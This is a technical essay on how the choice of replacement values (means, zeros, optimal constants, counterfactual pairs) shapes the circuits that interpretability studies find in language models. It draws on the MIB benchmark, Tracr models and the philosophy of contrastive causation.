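Gao and colleagues instead froze every neuron or channel outside the circuit at its average over the model's pretraining data. The average doesn't contain the name of the variable in the current prompt, so a circuit without the name-copying step fails the task.

The main objections to averages come from causal scrubbing, a method Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022 for testing explanations of a network. If an explanation treats part of a network as irrelevant, causal scrubbing requires that replacing that part's value with its value on any other input in the data doesn't harm performance. Mean ablation is a weaker test because it tries only one value, the average. Gao and colleagues found the stricter requirement much harder to meet, and they concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by causal scrubbing's standards.

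They summarize Chan and colleagues' three objections to averages. An average can take the model off-distribution in an unprincipled way, it can affect measured performance unpredictably, and it removes variation that the model may depend on. Another circuit from the same work illustrates the off-distribution problem. To close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the model uses a channel that is positive if a double quote opened the string and negative if a single quote did. Averaging over both kinds of string gives the channel a value in between, which neither kind produces.

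Gao and colleagues reply that such errors mostly make a circuit look worse. A strange value outside the circuit affects the result only if the circuit depends on parts it supposedly doesn't need, and even then it should hurt performance much more often than help it. Unpredictable effects add noise and probably make circuits look larger than they are. To guard against the loss of useful variation, they also replaced the circuit's activations with their averages and left the rest of the model intact, and performance collapsed.

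The reply about strange values is weaker than it looks, because a search produced these circuits. The pruning algorithm looks for a small set of parts that gives a low loss with everything else frozen. If an unusual combination of averages lowers the loss, the algorithm may well find it. The reverse test would not catch this, because it shows only that the model needs the circuit, and the circuit could still work differently when the rest of the model is frozen.

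A researcher who uses a mean must also choose the dataset to average over. Wang and colleagues used their three-name sentences, while Gao and colleagues used Python code in general. The choice matters for anything that all the sentences in a narrow dataset have in common. For example, a head in GPT-2 small that signals only that the next word should be a name would have much the same output on every IOI sentence. Replacing that output with its average over IOI sentences would do almost no harm, so the head would seem unimportant. Replacing it with its average over ordinary text would remove the signal. A narrow average can therefore hide a component's role in the same way a pair can. A broad average avoids much of this problem, but it also brings general-purpose components into the circuit, and these may reveal little about the task itself.

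Even with a fixed dataset, the way activations are averaged can matter. Li and Janson averaged them separately at each token position, but IOI sentences vary in length. Only the longest sentence has a token at the last position, so the average there is that sentence's own activation, and replacing the activation with this average removes nothing. To avoid this, they pooled the positions from the length of the shortest sentence onward.

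### A constant chosen to do the least harm

Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to measure how well a model could have done a task without a given component. They distinguish two ways replacing an activation can hurt performance. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts wrong information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or has to work with conflicting signals it never encountered in training. Only the harm from deletion measures what the component contributed.

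They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed, a sensible classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5, for a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher patches in the activation from the other input, the classifier assigns probability 1 to the wrong label, and the divergence is infinite, even though the patched activation is in-distribution. Minimal pairs that reverse the answer are therefore a problem when the aim is to measure how much a component contributes.

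Optimal ablation keeps spoofing as low as a constant can. It holds component *A* at the value

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, L\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big)$$

where *M*(*x*) is the full model's prediction on input *x*, *M_A*(*x*, *a*) is its prediction with the component fixed at *a*, and *L* is the loss, usually KL divergence. The expectation runs over the inputs of the task.

Li and Janson call this choice canonical, "in a certain sense", because of a short proof. Any replacement that is independent of the current input, such as zero, the mean or the activation from a random sentence, is either a constant or a random choice among constants. The expected loss of a random choice is an average of the constants' expected losses, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. No such replacement can therefore have a lower expected loss than *a*\*. If one has a higher loss, the excess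 must come from spoofing, since neither it nor *a*\* contains any information about the input. In an appendix, Li and Janson are more cautious and accept that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure of importance is the correct one.

If the rest of the model responds linearly to the component and the loss is squared error, the optimal constant is the mean. In a real transformer the response is far from linear, and the optimal constant and the mean can differ widely. For the median attention head or MLP layer on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 33% of the loss under mean ablation and 11% of the loss under zero ablation.

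For a typical component, the loss with optimal ablation was 89% of the loss with counterfactual sentences in which all the names were new. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also closer to the ranking from these counterfactuals than to any other method's, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for means and 0.59 for zeros. Li and Janson expected this, because they regard a well-built counterfactual as the best of the older options. It shares most of its tokens with the clean prompt and so causes little spoofing. But averaged over all components, the loss was about eight times as high with counterfactuals as with optimal constants, which suggests that a few components look far more important under counterfactuals.

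Li and Janson also tried fitted constants in causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a constant where Meng and colleagues had added noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% with noise. For windows centered on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was only 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise. The peak is higher partly because they fitted the constant separately for each component to make restoring that component work as well as possible. The low values around layers 15 to 23 are more informative, since those windows had the same advantage.

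The method requires training the constants, and the best constants depend on which other parts of the model are ablated. Every candidate circuit would therefore need new constants, so ACDC and edge attribution patching cannot use the method to search for circuits. Li and Janson wrote their own search algorithm, uniform gradient sampling, which can learn the constants and the circuit together. When Mueller and colleagues built the MIB benchmark, they found that optimal constants took too long to compute for larger models, and that uniform gradient sampling needed more memory than an 80-gigabyte GPU has.

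Li and Janson also acknowledge that optimal constants may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely when the task is complex, because spare mechanisms waste capacity. However, GPT-2 small does have spare mechanisms for IOI, called Backup Name Mover Heads.

Optimal ablation can still miss important components when the dataset is narrow. If a component has the same activation on every input in the task, the best constant is that activation. Substituting it changes nothing, so the component's measured importance is zero, even if the model would fail without it.

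### Finding circuits without a second input

Other methods use only the clean prompt. They usually compare each activation with a baseline, often zero, and researchers may make a comparison again when they test the result.

Information flow routes, a method by Ferrando and Voita from 2024, measures how much of a component's input comes from each earlier component. In the version that Mueller and colleagues adapted for MIB, the importance of the edge from *u* to *v* is

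$$\frac{\max(\|a_v\|_1 - \|a_u - a_v\|_1,\, 0)}{\sum_{u'} \max(\|a_v\|_1 - \|a_{u'} - a_v\|_1,\, 0)}$$

where *a_v* is the total input to *v*, *a_u* is the output of *u*, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose *v* receives (3, 1) from one component and (1, 1) from another, so its total input is (4, 2), with a size of 6. Without the first component the input would be (1, 1), with a size of 2, so that component scores 6 − 2 = 4. The second scores 6 − 4 = 2. Dividing by the total gives shares of two-thirds and one-third.

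The calculation needs no counterfactual input, but it compares what *v* receives with what *v* would receive if *u* contributed nothing, so its baseline is zero. A component that supplies most of another's input gets a high score whether or not it affects the model's prediction, so Mueller and colleagues describe the method as non-causal.

Attribution graphs, from Anthropic's work on circuit tracing, follow the computation on a particular prompt through learned features instead of attention heads and neurons. The features come from cross-layer transcoders, which are trained to reproduce the output of the MLP layers while keeping only a few features active at a time. To trace how features influence each other, researchers replace the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations that hold for that prompt. In a linear model, a feature's contribution to a later value is its activation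 times a fixed coefficient. Setting the feature to zero would change the later value by the same amount, so zero is again the baseline. Zero is easier to defend here than for an attention head, because a sparse feature is inactive on most inputs. However, the features only approximate the original model, and Gao and colleagues warn that circuits built from them may partly reflect the chosen abstraction.

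*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar linear approximation on the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The main test is subject-verb agreement, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and the counterfactual "The parent" with "is". When inputs are paired, a neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two prompts, times the gradient of the logit difference. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behavior almost perfectly, and ablating them removed it.

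They then repeated the experiment without pairs, because researchers often have no hypothesis from which to build them. The score becomes the activation on the clean prompt times the gradient, which is equivalent to setting the counterfactual activation to zero. A neuron with an activation of 3 on both prompts and a gradient of 0.4 scores 0 with the pair and 1.2 without it, so the method now detects it.

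Arora and colleagues report that their findings also hold on unpaired data, but their test of the finished circuit still uses two baselines. They set the neurons outside the circuit to their averages over a dataset, and they measure performance as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", which takes the wrong answer from the counterfactual. A neuron that raises the logits of all verbs equally doesn't change this difference, so its gradient is zero and it scores zero with or without a pair.

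They also repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, in which a model has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering them (pushing their activations up or down). This is good causal evidence that the neurons matter, though the researcher still has to decide how far to push the activations.

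### MIB's comparison of replacement values

Mueller and colleagues compared several of these approaches on the same tasks. For each method, they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. They measured each circuit's faithfulness as the share of the full model's logit difference that it recovers, and calculated the area between the resulting curve and perfect faithfulness. A smaller area means that the circuits match the full model more closely. The table gives the results for IOI. The first three rows all use edge attribution patching and differ only in the replacement value.

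| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Means | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Optimal constants | 0.30 | 0.16 | Not run | Not run |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Paired inputs did best on every model. Their advantage was large on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen they beat optimal constants by only 0.01.

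These results can't settle the dispute, because the evaluation itself uses counterfactual pairs. Mueller and colleagues tested each circuit by filling every edge outside it with activations from the counterfactual prompt, whichever replacement value the method had used to find the circuit. If an edge carries something the model needs but that is the same on both prompts, leaving it out doesn't lower the circuit's score. A method based on means may rank that edge highly, which uses up one of the limited number of edges without raising the score. Mueller and colleagues, who hold that the counterfactual largely defines the task, expected pairs to score better for much the same reason, since the search and the evaluation then use the same kind of replacement.

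The mismatch does not explain why information flow routes did so badly on the larger models. The circuits that method found in Gemma and Llama were further from the full model than random circuits were, while using means, which has the same mismatch, scored 0.25 on Gemma and 0.04 on Llama.

Mueller and colleagues did not fully test optimal constants either. To save computation, they fitted one constant for each component in advance and then used it in edge attribution patching, whereas Li and Janson recommend learning the constants together with the circuit.

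One part of the benchmark avoids the mismatch. Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer, with six layers of four heads, to implement a known circuit for IOI, so they could check directly whether a method ranks the true edges above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one should score about 0.5. With edge attribution patching, means scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and pairs 0.73, although pairs did best on GPT-2 small. This is weak evidence for means because it comes from a single small model. The random ranking scored 0.44 instead of 0.5, so the 0.05 gap between means and pairs could also be chance. The highest score, 0.81, came from pairs combined with a more accurate version of attribution patching, which Mueller and colleagues did not try with means or constants.

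### How much the pairing itself contributes

A curated set of counterfactuals supplies a partner for each prompt and the answer the model should give after the swap. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, measured the value of each separately. They were looking for a small set of directions within a layer's activation that carries one variable, rather than for a circuit. The variable was the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

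In one of their examples, the prompt says that coconuts are brown, asks what color they are, and gives four options labeled X, C, P and A, with brown second. The partner prompt asks a different question whose correct option is fourth. If the chosen directions encode the correct option's position, copying their values from the partner prompt into the original should change the model's answer from C to A.

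Muratore and Mathis trained the directions at layer 17 of Gemma-2 2B. They either kept the benchmark's curated partners or shuffled them among the prompts. For the training target, they used either the correct answer for the swap or an answer read from the model's own predictions. The table shows how often the swap produced the expected answer in testing.

| Partners | Target from the model's own predictions | Correct answer as target |
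|---|---|---|
| Curated | 89.94% | 91.40% |
| Shuffled | 89.87% | 90.06% |

Shuffling lowered the score by 0.07 points with one target and 1.34 with the other. Results at this site varied by about 0.9 points between training runs, and a single test pair accounts for 0.8 points, so neither drop is large.

The number of available partners mattered more. Drawing partners only from the 108 prompts already used as clean inputs lowered accuracy to 84.24%. Dropping the list of pairs and using all 383 suitable prompts raised it to 90.84%, close to the result with full supervision. Random pairing can draw on many more prompts because it needs no list of pairs.

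The experiment covers one task, one model and one layer. Every swap still takes its activations from a second, realistic prompt, and the questions all share a template. With less uniform prompts, the choice of the second prompt can matter a great deal. The IOI sentences in Li and Janson's experiments came from several templates, so two randomly chosen sentences often differed at nearly every token position. The best 1,000-edge circuit they found using random IOI sentences as replacements had more than five times the loss of the best one found using matched counterfactuals.

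## The view that the counterfactual input is part of the question

Miller and colleagues argue that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher also chooses how to ablate the rest of the model and how to score the output. Mueller and colleagues designed the MIB benchmark around the same idea, and write that the counterfactual input "defines the task to a large extent". By contrast, advocates of minimal pairs and advocates of averages often argue as if each set of prompts had one correct circuit, which the right replacement values would reveal.

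The question "Why does GPT-2 small output 'Mary'?" can mean several things, including why the model outputs "Mary" rather than "John" and why it outputs "Mary" rather than "the". A component that carries only the information that a name should come next helps explain the second but not the first. On this view, every patching result answers a "rather than" question, and the counterfactual input supplies the alternative.

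### A toy case

Suppose a model's logit for "Mary" is 2*N* + 3*D*. *N* is 1 if the next word should be a name, and *D* is 1 if Mary is the name that occurs only once. Each is 0 otherwise. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", both are 1, so the logit is 5. The table shows how far the logit falls when a researcher replaces *N* or *D* alone.

| Source of the replacement | Value of *N* | Value of *D* | Drop from replacing *N* | Drop from replacing *D* |
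|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence with Mary doing the giving | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| An unrelated sentence, such as "The sky is" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| An average over IOI sentences, half with the answer "Mary" and half with "John" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

If the researcher keeps every part whose replacement causes a drop of at least 1, the circuit contains both *N* and *D* when the replacements come from the unrelated sentence, but only *D* with the other two choices. The formula is the same in all three cases, and all six drops are correct.

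The average also halves the effect of *D*. With a cutoff of 2 instead of 1, the swapped-name prompt would still give a circuit containing *D*, while the average would give an empty one.

Testing the finished circuit doesn't reveal that *N* is missing if the test uses the same replacement as the search. With *D* intact, the logit stays at 5 when *N* is taken from the swapped-name prompt, but drops to 3 when *N* is taken from the unrelated sentence.

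Miller and colleagues describe the same choice for the real IOI circuit. They suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation for those who take that decision as given. The distinction is sound, but the two methods don't always match it. In the toy case, *N* = 0 happens to mean that no name is due, but in a trained model zero is an arbitrary value. Mean ablation doesn't always hold the decision fixed either, because averaging over ordinary text would bring *N* close to 0.

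### A transformer with a known circuit

Miller and colleagues also studied the problem in transformers whose algorithms they knew in advance. They used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One program, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". For the sequence y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

The compiled model uses only one attention head and one MLP layer. One edge runs directly from the input to the attention head, and the model uses it only to get the position of each character. Positions do not depend on which characters fill them, so replacing the edge's activation with one from another sequence removes nothing the model needs. Replacing the activation with zeros destroys the position information. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample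 ablation.

This explains why ACDC did well on such models with zeros but poorly with counterfactual activations. Conmy and colleagues defined the true circuit as the edges the model needs under zero ablation. With counterfactual activations, ACDC's criterion did not require keeping the position edge, but the scoring counted its absence as an error.

Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit as the edges needed under resampling, and tested ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring against it. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which parts it can ablate without changing the model's predictions, and head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each part. All three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly for X-Proportion and for a second compiled model that reverses a sequence.

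The evidence is clearest for ACDC, which already worked on edges. The other two algorithms originally scored whole components, and the earlier study included every edge between two important components, even if the edge itself had no effect. Miller and colleagues first adapted both algorithms to score edges, so the perfect results for these two algorithms depend on that change as well as on the new definition.

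Someone who believes in a single correct circuit could reply that the compiled program does use position information. Anyone rebuilding the model would need the edge, so zero ablation finds the whole mechanism and resampling finds only part of it. This reply works well for compiled models, where researchers can read each edge's contribution from the program, but it is harder to extend to trained models, where a zero activation may not mean that information is missing. The whole mechanism behind an answer of "Mary" would also include everything the model uses to read English, and few researchers want all of that in an IOI circuit. Miller and colleagues leave the researcher to decide whether working out positions is part of the task.

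### Fixed and purpose-built pairs in MIB

If the counterfactual defines the task, two methods tested with different counterfactuals are being tested on different tasks. MIB therefore fixes the counterfactual for each prompt. Mueller and colleagues give IOI as an example. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, rather than simply producing the indirect object.

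They make the same point about the metric. If *N* in the toy case raises the logit of every name by 2, its effect cancels out in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", whatever the counterfactual, but not in the difference between "Mary" and "the".

MIB's multiple-choice tasks show how to design counterfactuals for a specific question. One prompt contains the statement that a box is brown, a question about its color, and the options gray, black, white and brown, labeled A to D, so the right answer is D. Mueller and colleagues hypothesize that the model first finds the position of the right option, here fourth, and then looks up the letter at that position. To find where the model stores each piece of information, they use counterfactuals that change the position of the answer, the letters, or both.

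For an example of each kind, the table shows what the model should output when an activation from the counterfactual is patched into the original prompt, depending on what that activation represents.

| Counterfactual prompt | Its own answer | Output if the activation represents position | Output if the activation represents the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown moves to second place | B | B | B |
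| The letters become W, X, Y and Z | Z | D | Z |
| Both changes | X | B | X |

If the counterfactual input only moves the answer, patching gives B whether the activation represents the answer's position or its letter. Changing only the letters distinguishes these two cases, but the output is then D both when the activation represents position and when it has no role. With both changes, the output is B for position, X for the letter and D for neither.

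Mueller and colleagues found good evidence that models represent both variables, the letter and the position. They used distributed alignment search, which learns the directions in an activation that best match a hypothesis. At the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, patching along these directions produced the predicted output in 100% of cases for the letter and 91% for position. Patching the entire activation also reached 100% for the letter, but only 68% for position. A researcher who had only moved the answer could not have told which of the two variables a successful patch had transferred.

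### Contrastive explanation and causation

Philosophers studied "rather than" questions long before activation patching existed. In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton discusses an older example about a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government's failure to store food. In Lipton's analysis, they are asking different questions about the same event. The drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while the lack of reserves may explain why India, rather than other countries that also had a drought, had a famine.

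Lipton argues that we should usually explain such a contrast by citing a cause that is present in one case and has no counterpart in the other. Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of the disease, only if Jones did not also have syphilis. Patching with a minimal pair works in much the same way, so it does not identify components whose activations are the same in both runs.

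Lipton also points out that a contrast holds fixed everything the two cases share, including similarities nobody has noticed. Minimal pairs are therefore convenient, because the researcher doesn't have to list the grammar and general knowledge the two prompts share. The risk is that a shared detail can hide a step in the model's computation, such as the name-copying step in Gao and colleagues' sparse transformer.

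Another of Lipton's examples supports narrow contrasts. A car is belching black smoke, and its owner gets a complete list of conditions that together guarantee the smoke. Many of these are also needed for the engine to run at all, so removing one might only stop the car. To repair it, the owner would find it more useful to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Similarly, a researcher who wants to change which name a model outputs has little use for a circuit that includes everything needed to output any name.

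Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* applies the idea to causation itself. A railway switch has three settings. "Local" takes the train slowly to the station, "express" takes it there quickly, and "broken" sends it to disaster. Someone sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive. The setting caused their arrival if the alternative was broken, but not if the alternative was express, since they would have arrived either way. Compared with express, though, it did cause them to arrive slowly rather than quickly.

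The example shows that both the cause and the effect need an alternative. In *Contrastive Causation* (2005), Schaffer therefore argues that causation relates four things: one event rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. Patching with a logit difference has the same structure. A head's activation on the clean prompt, rather than its activation on the counterfactual prompt, causes the model to favor "Mary" rather than "John". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* also describes simpler views, in which only the cause or only the effect has an alternative. A patching study that measures just the logit of "Mary" fits the first view, since it compares two activations but doesn't name a second answer.

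### Whether this makes findings arbitrary

Defenders of this view usually argue that a result is objective once its contrast is stated. They are responding to the concern that researchers can find whatever they like by choosing the contrast, since the contrast changes the circuit. In the toy case, anyone who uses the swapped-name prompt will get drops of 0 and 3. In the compiled models, three quite different algorithms found the same circuit once the definition matched the ablation.

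Results from a stated contrast can also count against the researcher's hypothesis. For MIB's addition task, Mueller and colleagues chose a contrast to reveal whether models store a carried one as a separate variable. The sum 17 + 25 is 42 and requires a carry, while 30 + 47 doesn't. If the model stores the carry in some activation, patching that activation from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. On Llama-3.1 8B, the best method and layer gave the predicted answer in only 65% of cases, and the results on Gemma-2 2B were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues conclude that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a form the methods can't detect.

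The reply holds only if the patched run tests the intended question. If noise stops the Name Mover Heads from working, as Zhang and Nanda suspected, the result may be reproducible and still fail to explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John". A pair of prompts may also differ in several ways at once. Lipton leaves open how to explain a contrast when several differences contribute or work against each other, and the same problem arises in patching whenever a swap changes both the answer and its position.

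The fact that each question has an objective answer also doesn't help a researcher choose between questions. A researcher who wants a component not to matter could pick a contrast that leaves its activation unchanged, then accurately report that patching it has no effect. If the researcher states the contrast, readers can notice this, but they still need an argument that the question was the right one.

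Some philosophers reject the idea that causal claims depend on the alternatives a speaker has in mind. Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, hold that one event causes another if at least one relevant change to the first would have made a significant difference to the second. By this standard, *N* belongs in the toy circuit because replacing its activation with the one from the unrelated sentence lowers the logit by 2, even though its effect is zero in the other two rows. A circuit would then contain every component that matters under at least one relevant replacement.

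This would restore a single circuit for each behavior, and it suits researchers who want to know everything a model relies on. But they would have to decide which replacements are relevant. Setting almost any activation to an extreme enough value will change the output, so without a restriction the circuit would contain nearly the whole model. For ordinary events, Montminy and Russo always count complete elimination as relevant, along with everything between an event and its absence. If a cup of coffee contains 10 milligrams of poison, the relevant alternatives include 9 milligrams, 8 milligrams and none. They also appeal to general human expectations about what is normal, but people have no such shared expectations about activations. The nearest substitute may be the values an activation takes on ordinary text, though the researcher would still have to say which text.

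Interpretability researchers don't need to settle whether causation relates two things or includes contrasts as well. Céspedes and Baumann (2022), in *Contextual causal dependence and causal contrastivism*, argue that either view is compatible with accepting that causal claims depend on context. Both camps agree that a cause makes a difference relative to some alternative, which is the important point for patching. They disagree about who or what selects that alternative.

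### Causes that a stated contrast still misses

Even a well-chosen and clearly stated contrast can fail to reveal a cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains why, using examples from the philosophy of causation. In one example of what philosophers call overdetermination, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks shatter it at the same moment. If either of them had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause.

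The toy model can show how this differs from the problem of choosing a contrast. Suppose two components, *D*₁ and *D*₂, both mark Mary as the name that occurs once, and the logit is 2*N* plus 3 times the larger of the two, which makes them an OR gate. Replacing either component alone has no effect with any of the three counterfactuals, so changing the counterfactual doesn't reveal their role. Denoising does, as with any OR gate, because restoring either component in the swapped-name run raises the logit from 2 to 5.

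Mueller therefore recommends testing components both ways, by removing their activity where they are active and by adding it where they are not. Varied data can also help distinguish components. If one neuron detects geographical terms and another detects political terms, and both lead a model to predict country names, they may seem interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts. A broader set would include cases where only one of them responds.

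It is unclear how often this happens. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same answer, their effects usually add up, so removing one still causes a measurable drop. The evidence is better for a related pattern called preemption, where one cause acts and a backup takes over only if the first fails. The Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small are an example. Researchers can find such backups by ablating the components they have already identified and retesting the rest.

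A can also cause B, and B cause C, without A causing C. For example, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder causes the hiker to duck, and ducking saves the hiker, but the boulder doesn't cause the hiker to survive, since without it there would have been no danger. Similarly, an early component in a network can affect a later one that affects the output, even though changing the early component barely changes the output.

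Mueller found a case of this in Pythia 70M, a small language model. In 2024, Marks and colleagues had traced how the model continues a numbered list from 3 to 4. They built their circuit from features, which are interpretable directions that a separate network learns from the model's activations. The circuit contained a layer-3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit fed into that feature. Mueller kept their method and changed only the target, from the difference between two output logits to the activation of that feature. The new circuit included first-layer features that detect particular numbers, then features for sequences of numbers in any order, then features for increasing sequences.

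The first circuit explains why the model prefers one token to another, and the second explains why the feature is active. This is a single case, and Mueller labeled the features by hand. But it shows, in a trained model, that changing only which effect is studied can uncover a mechanism that the output alone doesn't reveal.

### What a paper can mean by "the circuit"

*Interpretability in the Wild* is the usual source for "the IOI circuit". Wang and colleagues tested the circuit using average activations over three-name sentences and scored it by logit difference. Strictly speaking, then, the circuit explains why GPT-2 small prefers the indirect object to the subject, given that the sentence follows a familiar template and a name is due. It doesn't explain how the model recognizes that a name is due, because the three-name sentences also call for a name.

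Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, makes a similar point about philosophers who look for "the causal relation" between two events. Hitchcock argues that the problem is the word "the", since events can be connected in many ways and each connection may be objective. Likewise, two papers can report different circuits for IOI without contradicting each other if the counterfactual prompts replaced the repeated name in one and the first two names in the other. They disagree only if they get different results for the same contrast, measured in the same way.

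This affects how researchers judge new methods. Many studies score a discovery algorithm by how many edges it recovers from an earlier circuit found by hand. Miller and colleagues warn that such scores can mislead if the earlier study used a different ablation. The algorithm may lose points for leaving out an edge that its own contrast doesn't require, as ACDC did with the position edge, or gain points for including edges that only the earlier contrast required.

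Claims that a component plays no part in a behavior need the most care, because a researcher would have to rule out an effect under every relevant contrast, and also the possibility that another component compensates for it. One well-chosen contrast is enough to show that a component matters to some aspect of a task. In the toy case, the result with the swapped-name prompt supports the claim that *N* doesn't affect the choice between Mary and John, but not the broader claim that the model could do the task without *N*.

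## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

When two studies report different circuits for the same behavior, the model may be doing the task in two ways, or the studies may have found different parts of one mechanism. Comparing the two lists of edges isn't enough to tell which is true. Researchers also need to know whether each circuit works under the conditions used to find the other.

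### Overlap and transfer

The usual measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two 100-edge circuits that share 50 edges contain 150 different edges between them, so their Jaccard index is 50/150, or 0.33, although each contains half of the other. The index also falls when circuits differ in size. A 50-edge circuit entirely inside a 100-edge circuit scores only 0.5. Some studies therefore also report recall, the share of one circuit's parts that the other contains. The index expected by chance is low, about 0.05 for two random circuits that each hold 10% of a model's edges.

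In a transfer test, researchers find a circuit under one condition and measure how well it works under another. The conditions can differ in their clean prompts, their counterfactuals or both.

Low overlap combined with high transfer suggests a single mechanism with interchangeable parts. In the toy model, *D*₁ and *D*₂ both mark Mary as the name that occurs once, and either is enough, so ACDC removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. If one search keeps *D*₁ and another keeps *D*₂, the circuits differ but work on the same sentences. If the model instead used *D*₁ for some sentences and *D*₂ for others, each circuit would fail on the other's sentences.

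Circuits can transfer from one counterfactual to another but not in the other direction, even when the mechanism stays the same and only the counterfactual changes. In the toy model with a logit of 2*N* + 3*D*, the circuit containing both parts passes with either the swapped-name prompt or the unrelated sentence, while the circuit containing only *D* fails with the unrelated sentence.

A circuit can also pass a transfer test for the wrong reason. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit on texts that repeat both names by adding that Mary was happy before John gives the drink. The algorithm attributed to the circuit should fail here, because no name occurs only once. But the circuit's logit difference was 2.72, higher than the full model's 2.12. With a third "Mary" in the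 text, the figures were 3.17 and 1.23.

The testing procedure caused this by replacing every path outside the circuit with averages. Within the circuit, only the second "John" has a path from the input to the Duplicate Token Heads. No information about the repeated "Mary" reaches those heads, so the circuit always steers away from "John". A high score alone can mislead, so a transfer test has to compare the circuit with the full model on the new prompts. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the longer texts, they found all the original heads again, with edge overlaps of 92% and 85%.

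### Changing only the counterfactual

Few studies hold the clean prompts fixed and vary only the counterfactual. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It studies ESM-3, a model trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, sometimes with mutations. If an amino acid is missing from one copy, the model can use the other to predict it.

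In every counterfactual, the researchers left the copy with the gap unchanged and damaged the other copy. They did this in one of four ways: replacing each amino acid with its most likely evolutionary substitute, replacing half of them with their least likely substitutes, shuffling the segment, or blanking it out. For each counterfactual, they searched for a circuit of attention heads and MLP layers that kept 85% of the model's performance.

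The most likely substitutes gave the smallest circuits, and the other circuits contained most of the same components plus some extra ones. Each circuit was also about as faithful when tested with the other counterfactuals. When the researchers repeated the search for individual neurons using the shuffled segments, they recovered 83% of the neurons they had found with likely substitutes. Those neurons make up under 2% of the model's total, so chance can't explain the match. Recovery was lower, at 73.5%, among neurons that seem to encode biological properties such as which amino acids resemble each other, where one would expect a counterfactual built from similar amino acids to influence the result.

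Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the counterfactual affects how compact a circuit is more than it affects the underlying mechanism. Their evidence supports this for counterfactuals that test the same thing. All four compare a protein that has a repeat with one that doesn't, and the team chose them partly because they damaged the model's predictions about equally. A counterfactual that kept the repeat and changed only the amino acid opposite the gap would test something different, much as swapping the names does in IOI. The resulting circuit might leave out the components that detect the repeat.

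*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) reports a smaller check in a language model. Shown examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, Gemma-2 9B often answers 3+3 with 7. By patching between these prompts and prompts with correct sums, Ye, Jia and Ren found six attention heads that carry the extra "add one" step from the examples to the final answer. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from the correct-sum prompt lowered accuracy on the off-by-one task from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs with zeros, or with averages over 100 ordinary addition prompts, had the same effect.

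The agreement is reassuring about those six heads, but Ye and colleagues had already chosen them using paired prompts. They did not repeat the search with zeros or averages, which might have found other heads. They also took their averages from ordinary addition, which lacks the "add one" step just as the paired prompts do. Because every result was at 0% or 100%, the test could not show moderate differences between the methods.

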